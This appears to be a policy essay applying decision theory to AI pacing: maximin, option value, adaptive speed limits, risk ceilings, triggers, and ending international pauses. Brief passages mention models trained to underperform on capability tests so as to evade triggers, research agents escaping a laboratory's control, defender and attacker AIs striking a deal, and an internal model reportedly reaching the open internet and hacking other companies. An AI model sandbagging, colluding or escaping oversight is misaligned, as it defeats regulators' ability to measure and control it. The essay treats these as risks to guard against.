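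As CSET suggests, an official with only a range of probabilities can check both ends of it. If every credible estimate is on the same side of the 7% break-even point, the experts' disagreement doesn't affect the choice. Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) recommends this kind of break-even analysis. In one of its examples, a regulation costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth having whatever the probabilities are. The estimates for AI fall on both sides of 7%. At 0.1%, continuing is worth 9.9 and slowing 4.0. At 20%, continuing is worth −12 and slowing −0.8.

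Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst case is −100 for continuing and −20 for slowing, so the maximin choice is to slow.

Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score available in the same state of the world. Continuing scores 80 points less than slowing if AI is dangerous, and slowing scores 6 points less than continuing if AI is safe. The largest regret is therefore 80 for continuing and 6 for slowing, so this rule also favours slowing.

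Cautious rules can also use a range of probabilities. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) lists gamma-maximin, which chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. Suppose the range runs from 0.1% to 10%. The lowest expected value is −1 for continuing and 1.6 for slowing, so an official using gamma-maximin would slow. But an official who wanted to minimise the largest expected regret would continue, because continuing could fall short of slowing by at most 2.6 points (if the probability is 10%), while slowing could fall short of continuing by 5.9 (if it is 0.1%). Two cautious officials who agree on the scores and the range can therefore disagree about what to do.

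### Adding a rival

The table leaves out rivals. Suppose the official adds a third state, in which the front-runner could manage its own AI but a careless rival will overtake it if it slows. In that state, slowing scores −100 and continuing scores −15.

| | AI is dangerous | AI is safe | A rival would overtake | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | −100 | 10 | −15 | −100 | 80 |
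| Slow | −20 | 4 | −100 | −100 | 85 |

After the official adds a column to the table, maximin gives a tie and minimax regret favours continuing, even though nobody has learned anything new about whether AI is dangerous.

Treating every state as equally likely doesn't solve the problem, because which option has the better average depends on the number of states. Slowing is better with two states, at −8 compared with −45, but continuing is better with three, at −35 compared with about −39.

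The result depends on the scores as much as on the list of states. If slowing scored −94 in the third state instead of −100, both maximin and minimax regret would favour slowing again. Nobody can score a future race between AI developers that precisely, so an official should be wary of any result that depends on a six-point difference.

Expected value also changes, but the official can at least see why. If the chance of danger is 20%, slowing is better as long as the chance of the rival state is below about 14%. The dispute is then about how close the rival is and how careless it would be, which intelligence agencies can investigate.

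An official can also look for another option, such as having the front-runner slow down but speed up again if the rival gets close. This might score −40 if AI is dangerous, 5 if it is safe and −35 if a rival would overtake. It isn't the best choice in any of the three states, but it avoids disaster in all of them. Its worst score is −40 and its largest regret is 20, so it ranks above the original two options under both cautious rules.

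### Who writes the list

Whoever lists the outcomes can largely decide the verdict. Without lying, a company that wants to continue can add an outcome involving China, and a campaigner who wants a halt can leave it out.

Nobody can write a complete list of the harms AI might cause. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that many of them are harms nobody has yet imagined. A drug regulator worried about liver damage, by contrast, already knows what it looks like and how to measure it. People also tend to assume that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened.

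Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The U.S. government already has insurers do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a specific street corner in Atlanta. Keeping the two groups independent helps because the people who describe a catastrophe don't also estimate its probability.

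The list also needs a lower limit on plausibility, since maximin gives a far-fetched disaster the same weight as a likely one. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that scholars of precaution all seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility, but they find it harder to agree on what counts as realistic. A government could publish its list before scoring the options, let companies and their critics propose additions, and require a plausible mechanism for each entry. It should apply the same test to the dangers of slowing and of carrying on.

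### When maximin makes sense

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin in a 2006 essay that Sunstein discusses at length. Gardiner borrowed three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice.

- Nobody has reliable probabilities.
- The people choosing care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they could hardly accept.

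Gardiner imagines a choice between two gambles. One either pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the odds, the extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot. He adds that the threat must be credible, and he thinks climate change meets all his conditions.

Sunstein objects that the argument risks being trivial. People should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so, but real policies rarely require so little sacrifice. He points out that eliminating the worst cases for AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. *There is no core to precaution* objects more generally that precaution is a collection of different practices that no single rule can capture.

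Sunstein's objection applies much more strongly to some AI measures than to others. Companies and their customers would lose little if the law required reports on automated research, so Gardiner's conditions come close to justifying that requirement. A long halt fails the condition about gains, because patients waiting for cures care a great deal about what faster research might bring.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) writes that the rule is generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, but he allows exceptions, including some cases in which nobody can assign probabilities. In a 2024 essay, he writes that maximin makes most sense in such cases when the worst case under one option is much worse than under the other, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and following the rule would not cause extremely large losses. Officials can often judge these conditions roughly without knowing any probabilities.

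Economists have objected that maximin assumes people would give up any gain to avoid even the smallest risk. Sunstein replies that this objection doesn't apply when nobody knows how small the risk is, though he concedes that it can work when people know the probability is within a low range. He worries more that a society could spend so much on removing each of 20 possible catastrophes with unknown odds that it has nothing left for serious harms it knows are 90% likely.

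The main weakness of Sunstein's conditions is that people disagree about the sizes he wants officials to compare. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases will see a much larger difference in gains than someone who expects modest progress. Sunstein accepts that the hardest cases need a judgement that decision theory can't supply. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the odds of a genuine catastrophe are unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise, and he includes AI among his examples.

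### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that some risks should never go into a cost-benefit analysis. They call these risks of ruin, meaning losses from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses everything. Their first argument is that even a small risk of ruin accumulates with repetition. A one-in-10,000 chance may seem acceptable once, but someone who takes it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin, and someone who keeps taking it will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

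In their other argument, they treat human extinction as an infinite harm because it would last forever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, outweighs every finite benefit. They therefore put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and require near-certainty that it is safe.

Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle only to harm that could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably, but would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would be local. AI systems that could copy themselves across computer networks look more like the crops. Taleb and colleagues also argue that doubts about a scientific model justify more caution, because disaster is harder to rule out when the model is less reliable.

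The main objection is a version of Sunstein's complaint that strong precaution forbids every option. If slowing could let a careless rival cause human extinction, both slowing and continuing have an infinite expected loss, even if one is a hundred times more likely to end in extinction. The sensible response is to choose the option with the lower probability of ruin, but that requires the probability estimates that the argument was meant to make unnecessary.

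The argument from repetition also depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If the first generation of AI research systems carries a 1% risk and each later generation carries half the risk of the previous one, the total never reaches 2%. The argument is therefore a good reason to reject a permanent allowance of risk per month or per model, but a weaker reason to reject a risk that is falling quickly.

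### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about climate change using standard economic methods. His argument concerns probability distributions with fat tails, in which probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse. If each disaster in a series is ten times as bad as the one before but 100 times less likely, the later disasters together add only about 11% to the expected harm of the first. If each is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much expected harm as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

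Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that such tails are hard to avoid, because experience provides little evidence about events far outside it. He very roughly estimated a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. In his model, the expected loss has no limit unless the analyst assumes some value for avoiding the end of civilisation, and the answer then depends heavily on that value. Weitzman concludes that the burden of proof falls on anyone whose cost-benefit analysis leaves out the tail.

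William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought this reversal of the burden went too far. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) shows that a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. The model also treats zero consumption as infinitely bad, which leads to absurd results. For example, society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^20.

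Nordhaus also points out that Weitzman's theorem does not include policies. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect how much a government spends on asteroid defence. The case for slowing AI likewise depends on how much slowing would reduce the probability of the worst outcomes.

The number of people alive limits the deaths that AI could cause now, so the expected number of deaths can't be infinite. But very unlikely accidents can still account for most of the expected deaths. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an accident that kills a million people and a 0.1% chance of one that kills all eight billion. The expected deaths are 10,000 from the smaller accident and eight million from the larger. An analysis that ignored the larger accident because it was unlikely would leave out more than 99% of the expected deaths.

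### The value of waiting to learn

The rules so far assume that a government decides only once, but it can slow down now and decide again when it knows more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when one choice is irreversible, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called option value, even for someone who isn't averse to risk. For example, a government that leaves wild land alone can still build on it later, but one that builds can't get the wilderness back.

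The first table shows how large this value might be. With a 5% chance of danger, continuing is worth 4.5 and slowing 2.8, so the government should continue. Now suppose that slowing for a year would reveal whether AI is dangerous. If it is, research stays slow and the score is −20. If it isn't, research resumes and the score is 8, slightly below 10 because of the lost year. Slowing is now worth 0.05 × (−20) + 0.95 × 8 = 6.6, which is better than the 4.5 from continuing. The probability of danger above which slowing is the better choice falls from 7% to 2.4%.

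This depends on the year being reasonably likely to provide an answer. At a 5% chance of danger, slowing is still the better choice as long as the chance of an answer is at least 45%. The case for slowing also depends on the harm being irreversible. If a government that continued could discover the danger in time to limit the damage to a score of −25 instead of −100, slowing would be the better choice only above a 29% chance of danger.

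Expecting to learn more later can justify either more caution today or less. Christian Gollier and colleagues showed in 2000 that people who expect better information later may feel able to take more risk now. Which effect is stronger depends on attitudes to risk. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied the idea of learning over time to technologies such as AI and found that society should adopt them gradually. They also found that faster improvement can be a reason for slower adoption if the potential damage is large and grows with a technology's power.

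#### When learning comes only from building

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) point out in *Robust Technology Regulation* that Acemoglu and Lensman assume society learns at the same rate whatever it does. The economist Joshua Gans assumes instead that people learn about a technology's harms only by adopting it. In that case, the government will know no more about the harms at the end of a complete halt than at the start.

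During a pause in AI research automation, researchers can study existing models, test monitors and build better ones, but they can't find out how a much stronger model behaves until someone builds it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, think that the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments now looks premature, partly because continued scaling has taught people so much about AI's benefits and dangers. When some lessons come only from building, it makes more sense to move in small steps, with time to study each one, than to stop completely or go at full speed.

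Learning by building can also mislead a company. If the harms are rare and extreme, each month without a disaster makes the company slightly more confident, so it keeps building. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this can leave society with unlimited losses if the regulator relies on something like a steady tax on development. A hard limit prevents this because the company can't exceed it, however optimistic it becomes.

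### Speed limits

Their 2026 paper extends the result to a regulator that learns both from building and from waiting. The best policy in their model is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator raises the cap faster or slower as it learns. It sets the cap to follow the path it would choose if it ran the company itself with only its own information, and the company can always go more slowly.

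Suppose the company secretly learns that its system is more dangerous than the regulator thinks. If the danger is great enough, the company slows down by itself, and society would want that too because the company is more willing to take risks than society is. If the company learns instead that the system is safer, it would like to go faster, but the cap stops it and society loses some benefit. Either way, society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator had made every choice itself. No other policy gives a better guarantee across everything the company might know.

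Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. Companies therefore have less reason to ignore the limit in the hope that the regulator will give in.

The result assumes that nobody can reverse the technology once a company has scaled it up, and that the regulator can measure the level of the technology and enforce the cap. It also assumes that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is at least as willing to take risks, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. For AI, the assumption about knowledge is realistic, but measuring capability is difficult. The model also leaves out foreign rivals that could take the lead while the company obeys the limit.

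The "worst case" here ranges only over what the company might know and how much it might like risk. The regulator still starts with a probability that the technology is harmful and uses it to set the cap. A regulator who starts at 0.1% would set a much looser limit than one who starts at 20%. The theorem identifies the kind of rule to use, but not which starting probability is right. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them.

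### A risk ceiling with a deadline

A government might want to promise to keep both the risk low and the delay short. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates when it can keep both promises. The paper models a laboratory that divides its growing computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and researching safety. What the laboratory learns about safety lowers the risk from every later AI model.

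The scenario follows the AI Futures Project's example, in which the transition takes 18 months at full speed. The ceiling limits the combined risk from three companies to about 5% a month, or 1.6% each. Under the deadline, each milestone can arrive at most 12 months late, so the transition can take at most 30 months.

Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the laboratory has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If it puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. Meeting the ceiling therefore takes at least 17 months, which is within the 30-month limit. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take at least 34 months, and no policy could meet both the ceiling and the time limit. Meeting both requires at least 57% of the productivity that Gan assumes.

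Even that minimum is optimistic, because a laboratory that spent everything on safety would never develop the final model. Gan therefore tests a plan that a laboratory could carry out. The laboratory works only on safety for the first 12 months. Then it does the capabilities development it would have done at full speed, a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so this development takes an eighth of that power instead of half, and the rest goes to safety.

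The plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8% under the plan, compared with 75% at full speed. At the assumed productivity, the chance under the plan is 2%. Customers get nothing for 30 months, a loss of 13% of the value of the laboratory's services over five years. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

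These figures depend on the scenario's magnitudes, which Gan describes as judgements, not estimates. The 75% risk and the year of delay also come from the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan infers it from the group's guess that regulation could reduce the risk to 40%. Treating that regulation as a 12-month pause, Gan calculates that safety research would have to remove 8.3% of the later danger each month, at the usual level of effort, to produce the reduction.

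Someone who started with a full-speed risk of 10% would get a minimum of about six months instead of 17, assuming every danger in the model shrank in proportion while the ceiling and the productivity of safety research stayed the same.

The plan also assumes that lessons from early AI models still apply to later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost, the plan works only if safety research is more productive than Gan assumes. Stronger AI models might also make better research subjects, which would be a reason to pause later. In a variant of the model in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start a 12-month pause is after about nine months. But waiting reduces the risk only slightly, to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause that starts immediately, and neither pause meets the scenario's monthly ceiling.

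If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the risk of catastrophe, because people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer. Gan finds that limiting research to a small, fixed share of computing power would then raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. A pause at the start would still lower it slightly, but only because the laboratory would have more computing power afterwards and pass through the dangerous stages faster. That result assumes that moving faster adds no danger of its own.

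The model would be much more useful to a government if laboratories published how far safety work reduces a particular failure and whether the same fix still works on the next AI model. Until someone has those figures, a regulator can't guarantee both the risk ceiling and the deadline. It has to decide in advance whether to accept more risk or a longer delay if safety research is slow.

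## Choosing the measure, its triggers and the proof needed to end it

A government can start with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out not to exist, and ask for more proof before taking measures that would do more. In the earlier example, where a catastrophe does 10,000 units of harm, a reporting duty was worth having if the risk of catastrophe was above 0.2%, and a halt if it was above 10%. This table adds two measures between those, again with invented numbers.

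| Measure | Harm it does | Catastrophes it prevents | Worth having above a risk of | How easy it is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on automated research | 1 | 1 in 20 | 0.2% | Very easy |
| Outside monitoring and preparing to slow down | 5 | 1 in 10 | 0.5% | Easy |
| Limits on research | 100 | 1 in 4 | 4% | Harder: a lost lead may not come back |
| A long halt | 500 | 1 in 2 | 10% | Hardest: research teams break up and rivals move ahead |

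These thresholds compare each measure with doing nothing. A government that could limit research should also compare a halt with those limits. Moving from limits to a halt causes another 400 units of harm and prevents another quarter of catastrophes, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 16%. At a 12% risk, a halt is better than doing nothing but worse than the limits.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a similar test for a government's first measures. They should target only serious and irreversible harms, and be cheap or useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous. They should not slow the spread of existing AI, put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. One of the Institute's 23 proposals would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body,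 at least $84 million a year. The Institute also argues for preparing because, if something goes wrong and no plan exists, public pressure may produce a crude measure such as a ban on new data centres.

### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed putting most of the effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They also proposed research to reduce uncertainty. They argued that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, whereas resilience would help either way.

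Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives examples. For years, free software has found security flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders gained more from it than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. Governments could now pay people to find flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids, and have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. Restricting AI models, by contrast, would delay attackers by only a few months, because models anyone can download are not far behind the best ones.

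Kapoor and Narayanan think an intervention needs a stronger justification if it addresses harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order to halt AI research would act before the harm and would probably bypass Congress. The point about responsibility applies better to misuse, where restricting AI companies burdens the toolmaker instead of the criminal. But if a laboratory's own research agents escape its control, the laboratory is responsible.

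The main critics, at the AI Futures Project, argue in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that defence fails if the defenders' AI is as misaligned as the attackers', because the two AIs might strike a deal. They also object to treating uncertainty about a danger as evidence of safety. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay prompted the follow-up, argues that restricting what companies release is justified because AI develops dangerous abilities its makers did not expect.

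Resilience belongs near the top of the table because it needs little proof. But it does much more against criminals and clumsy agents than against a system that outwits all the defenders. It is also slow. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that it requires many agencies to work together, which the U.S. government does badly. AI could go through several doublings while hospitals replace their software. The two camps disagree less about measures that impose little burden than their titles suggest, since both want transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

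### Four ways to pace the frontier

The AI Futures Project set out four options for the United States in 2026. It would start with the simplest and move towards better ones that are harder to run. It would use either the minimum shares or the model lag, but not both.

| Option | What the company must do | What someone has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all its computing power to serve customers | That no computing power goes to training |
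| Minimum shares | Use, for example, 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | How the company divides its computing power, and that it publishes the safety work |
| Model lag | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months ago | Which model did each piece of work, and whether the work was AI research |
| Risk cap | Keep the assessed risk below a ceiling, such as 1% a month | How likely a catastrophe is, which assessors can only estimate |

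The pause is the easiest to check, but a company could use it to stockpile training data and make its software more efficient. The AI Futures Project treats it as a stopgap. Because a regulator can't reliably tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, the project would also require companies to publish their safety research. A company that did the wrong kind would then be funding work its competitors could use. But researchers might avoid using the company's best methods for fear of revealing them, which would make the safety work less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5% and raise it once the rules were working.

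Fixed shares also restrict research less as companies buy more chips. Gan (2026) assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a laboratory at full speed spends half its computing power on capabilities, and that cutting this to a quarter of that amount halves the pace of progress. The minimum shares in the table leave 5% for capabilities, and the AI Futures Project guesses that the published safety work would help capabilities about as much as another 5%. Together, these amount to a cut from 50% to 10%, which on Gan's assumption would leave progress at about 45% of its old pace. If computing power doubles every six months, 10% will support as much research after 14 months as 50% did at the start. The regulator would have to keep tightening the shares, which is why the AI Futures Project wants the government to measure capabilities as well.

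The model lag automatically restricts research more when AI progress is faster. When time horizons double every 3.6 months, a nine-month lag means doing research with models whose horizons are about 5.7 times shorter than those of the newest models, so under 5 hours instead of 27. If horizons doubled only once a year, they would be 1.7 times shorter. A sceptic who expects slow progress can therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to hinder research only slightly. Readers of the AI Futures Project's post objected that it is hard to define when training ends. They also worried that capabilities would build up without anyone seeing how the new models behave in use.

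Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), proposed a variant in which the leading laboratory may not use its best model for frontier research but everyone else may. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. This doesn't follow, because the second-placed laboratory could use the leader's model to build a better one. It would then become the leader and fall under the restriction itself, but the others could repeat the process.

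#### When a rival keeps racing

The best option may depend on what other countries do. In Gan's model, two countries racing at full speed together have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the front-runner alone adopts a monthly risk ceiling, that chance rises to 97%. A model lag raises it to 87%, while minimum shares that leave 5% for capabilities lower it to 41%.

The ceiling and the lag both reduce the danger from the front-runner's own AI. But they slow the front-runner mostly towards the end, when AI is most capable, so the rival catches up and the world spends longer with two very dangerous programmes. Minimum shares spread the delay more evenly. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, because more capable AI systems could do more useful safety work in the time gained. That argument is good if a country's rivals are slowing too, but much weaker if it is acting alone.

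Gan's ranking assumes that the danger ends for everyone as soon as one country finishes. If the rival's programme remains dangerous afterwards, the chance of catastrophe is 99% in a full-speed race and still 86% with the minimum shares. The inputs, including the 75% risk for the front-runner at full speed, are also illustrative.

### What existing law allows

The AI Futures Project thinks the U.S. government could already require companies to pace their research. Most lawyers who have examined the question are more doubtful. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) that a full system of tracking and licensing would almost certainly need new legislation, though existing powers could cover part of it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) found that no agency had the power to license models.

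The most likely existing tool is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Lawfare, a site on national security law, shortlisted it with two other statutes as a basis for compulsory vetting of models, and quickly dismissed the others. But another Lawfare article points out that Congress designed the Act's powers of compulsion for steel mills and tank factories. A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal added that the Act was meant to make factories produce more, so using it to make data centres do less research would reverse its purpose. Congress had last extended the Act through September 2026. According to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), the government planned in October to spend up to $150 million under it, but funding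 refineries is very different from ordering a laboratory to stop training.

The government used export controls more forcefully against AI on 12 June 2026, when it took a frontier Anthropic model offline, and it later negotiated the model's return (Spencer Fane, *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, 2026). The AI Futures Project's pause would do almost the reverse, stopping the research while keeping models available to customers. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Congress should write the authority into law, an agency should decide cases under it and courts should review the results, none of which happened in June.

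Reporting duties and company-run pilots can start soonest. Compulsory limits on research would be vulnerable in court without a new statute, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that an agency with the power to compel audits may need one too. The reader estimated that once a statute passed, ordinary rulemaking would take another 12 to 24 months. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* recommends that Congress exempt AI licensing from the usual public comment process, which would save time but also remove a check on badly designed rules.

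### If-then pacing

The Institute for Progress wants the government to plan its response in advance. CAISI would work with companies and outside experts to specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and set a threshold for each. A company could continue its research until it crossed a threshold, and would then move people and computing power from the risky research to safety work, to defences such as better cybersecurity, or to serving customers and building new products.

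This arrangement is attractive because people who disagree about the future can still agree to it. Someone who thinks AI will never automate most research expects the rule never to take effect, while someone who expects an intelligence explosion gets a commitment before it starts. The Institute does not think present automation justifies moving resources, and it notes that "paced" research might still improve AI much faster than today.

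The Institute's version is weaker than a full trigger. If a threshold were crossed, the government would consider moving resources but would not have to, and companies would not have to follow the guidelines to the letter. The Institute would also let companies decide whether to publish most measurements of their automated research. It would legally require disclosure only for risk management, incidents and the documents that set out how models are meant to behave. A company approaching the threshold would have good reason to stop publishing, so the government needs a legal right to the measurements behind the thresholds if they are to bind anyone.

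### One trigger from measurement to action

Suppose a government wants to slow AI research before any model reaches a time horizon of 100 hours. Capabilities will keep growing between the moment a model crosses the trigger and the moment research slows. The table compares a slow procedure with a fast one, using invented delays and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Stage | Slow procedure | Fast procedure |
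|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next test | Up to 3 months | None, because testing comes before a model's first internal use |
| Running and analysing the test | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| Hearing the company's objections | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| Drafting and issuing an order | 1 month | None, because the order takes effect automatically |
| Moving computing power to other uses | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Total | 6.5 months | 1.5 months |
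| Time horizon when research slows | 350 hours | 133 hours |

To slow research when models' horizons reach 100 hours, the government would have to set the slow procedure's trigger at about 29 hours, and public models had already reached 27 hours in November 2026. With the fast procedure, it could wait until 75 hours. If it had no statute ready and needed even a year of rulemaking first, horizons would grow tenfold in that time.

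A government that uses an out-of-date doubling time can set the trigger too high. The Institute for Progress, writing before METR's November update, used a doubling time of about seven months. With that figure, a government would set the slow procedure's trigger at 53 hours, and the slowdown would take effect at about 184 hours. If AI research automation shortened the doubling time to two months, even the 29-hour trigger would take effect at about 270 hours. The trigger should therefore include a rule for lowering it when progress speeds up.

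The rule also has to specify who gets the benefit of the doubt when measurements are uncertain. METR's horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which amounts to more than four months of progress. Anthropic's capability index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the trigger were twice the earlier rate, whichever side had the burden of proof would fail, because the interval includes values above and below 2. For a mild response, such as more frequent reports, it makes sense to act when the top of the interval exceeds the trigger. For an expensive one, the government should wait until the central estimate or even the bottom of the interval does.

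### How triggers fail

A trigger can be too vague for anyone to know whether a company has crossed it. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the June order against Anthropic showed the government has great power over frontier AI but no standard for when to use it. Companies can't plan around such a power, and an official who hesitates to use it has no rule to cite.

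The AI Futures Project's own starting point has a similar problem. The group would pace research aggressively from the arrival of the "Automated Coder", the stage at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. No company will test that preference, and the group admits that by the time everyone agrees the milestone has passed, AI may have reached more dangerous ones. A usable substitute would be something auditors can count, such as the share of code changes that no person reviewed.

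Triggers can also come too late because they depend on the wrong event, such as a model's release instead of its first internal use. Missed deadlines also delay them. The president's order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to develop a process for benchmarking frontier models, according to Spencer Fane, and they missed the deadline. At the current pace, 60 days is more than half a doubling period.

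Companies can game a trigger too, for example by training a model to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on research tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI review the company's training records. It also suggests keeping some tests private. If a rule covers any model above a certain score, a laboratory might instead split the work among several models just below it. This is harder to catch, so the government should test the whole system that does the research.

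The least reliable triggers depend on the developer's own measurements. If the law had set a trigger at twice the old rate of progress, Anthropic itself would have decided in August whether it had met that trigger, even though METR put one indicator at 1.97. The Institute for Progress points out that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

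Outside evaluators help, but companies grant them access to the laboratories voluntarily. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post warned that a company could cooperate while the findings were harmless, then restrict access when an audit threatened to constrain its training. Bank examiners avoid this problem because the law gives them access. A simpler safeguard is to treat loss of access as a trigger, so a company that shuts out its evaluators faces the same limits as one that crosses the threshold.

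### Who must prove that a slowdown can end

How to start a slowdown usually gets more attention than how to end it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them specifies what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Their drafters mostly dealt with countries that want to leave early.

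Finke graded several ways to relax a limit on the computing power used to train AI. The last column, added here, shows who loses if the evidence remains unsettled.

| What ends the limit | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Who loses if the evidence is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert approval or technical criteria | High | Medium | Developers |
| Consent of every country | Medium | High | Countries that want to resume |
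| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Those who want the limit |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Those who want the limit |

An expert council could compare the chance of catastrophe with and without the limit over a period such as the next 25 years. It can weigh evidence that no checklist covers, but governments might not share its priorities. One government might worry mainly about unemployment and another about AI escaping control. Whoever appoints the council also has great influence over its answer. Requiring scientific consensus, as the Superintelligence Statement does, reduces that influence but gives a few pessimists a veto.

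Technical criteria are more predictable, and a company knows what it has to achieve. But passing a test may prove less than it seems to. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours, and none got past its safeguards in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A criterion should therefore specify the required score, how hard the testers must try and who may take part.

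The absence of incidents under a limit is weak evidence that lifting it would be safe, because the limit keeps developers from building the most dangerous systems. Finke adds that someone who wanted the limit to continue could cause an incident on purpose.

Finke's own proposal combines several of these methods. Countries would limit AI for five years and create an organisation to draft the conditions for relaxing the limit. If they could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

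This gives researchers time to find out which conditions make sense. But extending the agreement takes consent, so a country that wants to resume could reject every condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that if unanimity looks unlikely, a chosen group of countries could decide. A stronger safeguard would be to agree at the start on provisional conditions that apply unless the countries replace them.

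### How long an agreement can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* gives a reason to doubt that five years is feasible. Gan models a front-runner country and a rival six months behind it. The rival advances partly by copying, which helps less as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch up with a front-runner that stopped. If both stop, the gap stays the same. But both keep adding chips, so the later the rival secretly restarts, the faster it catches up.

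Each country values cooperation at 2.5 units, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If one country cheats and the other discovers it in time, both end up in the race. Cheating therefore stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time to discover cheating, so keeping the same chance of discovery costs more.

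| Months into the pause | Rival's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because that is how much more cooperation is worth to it than a race. The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, and cooperation then stops being worthwhile even though the visible gap has not changed. Halving the cost extends the limit to 31.8 months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation lasts 25.5 months at the original monitoring cost.

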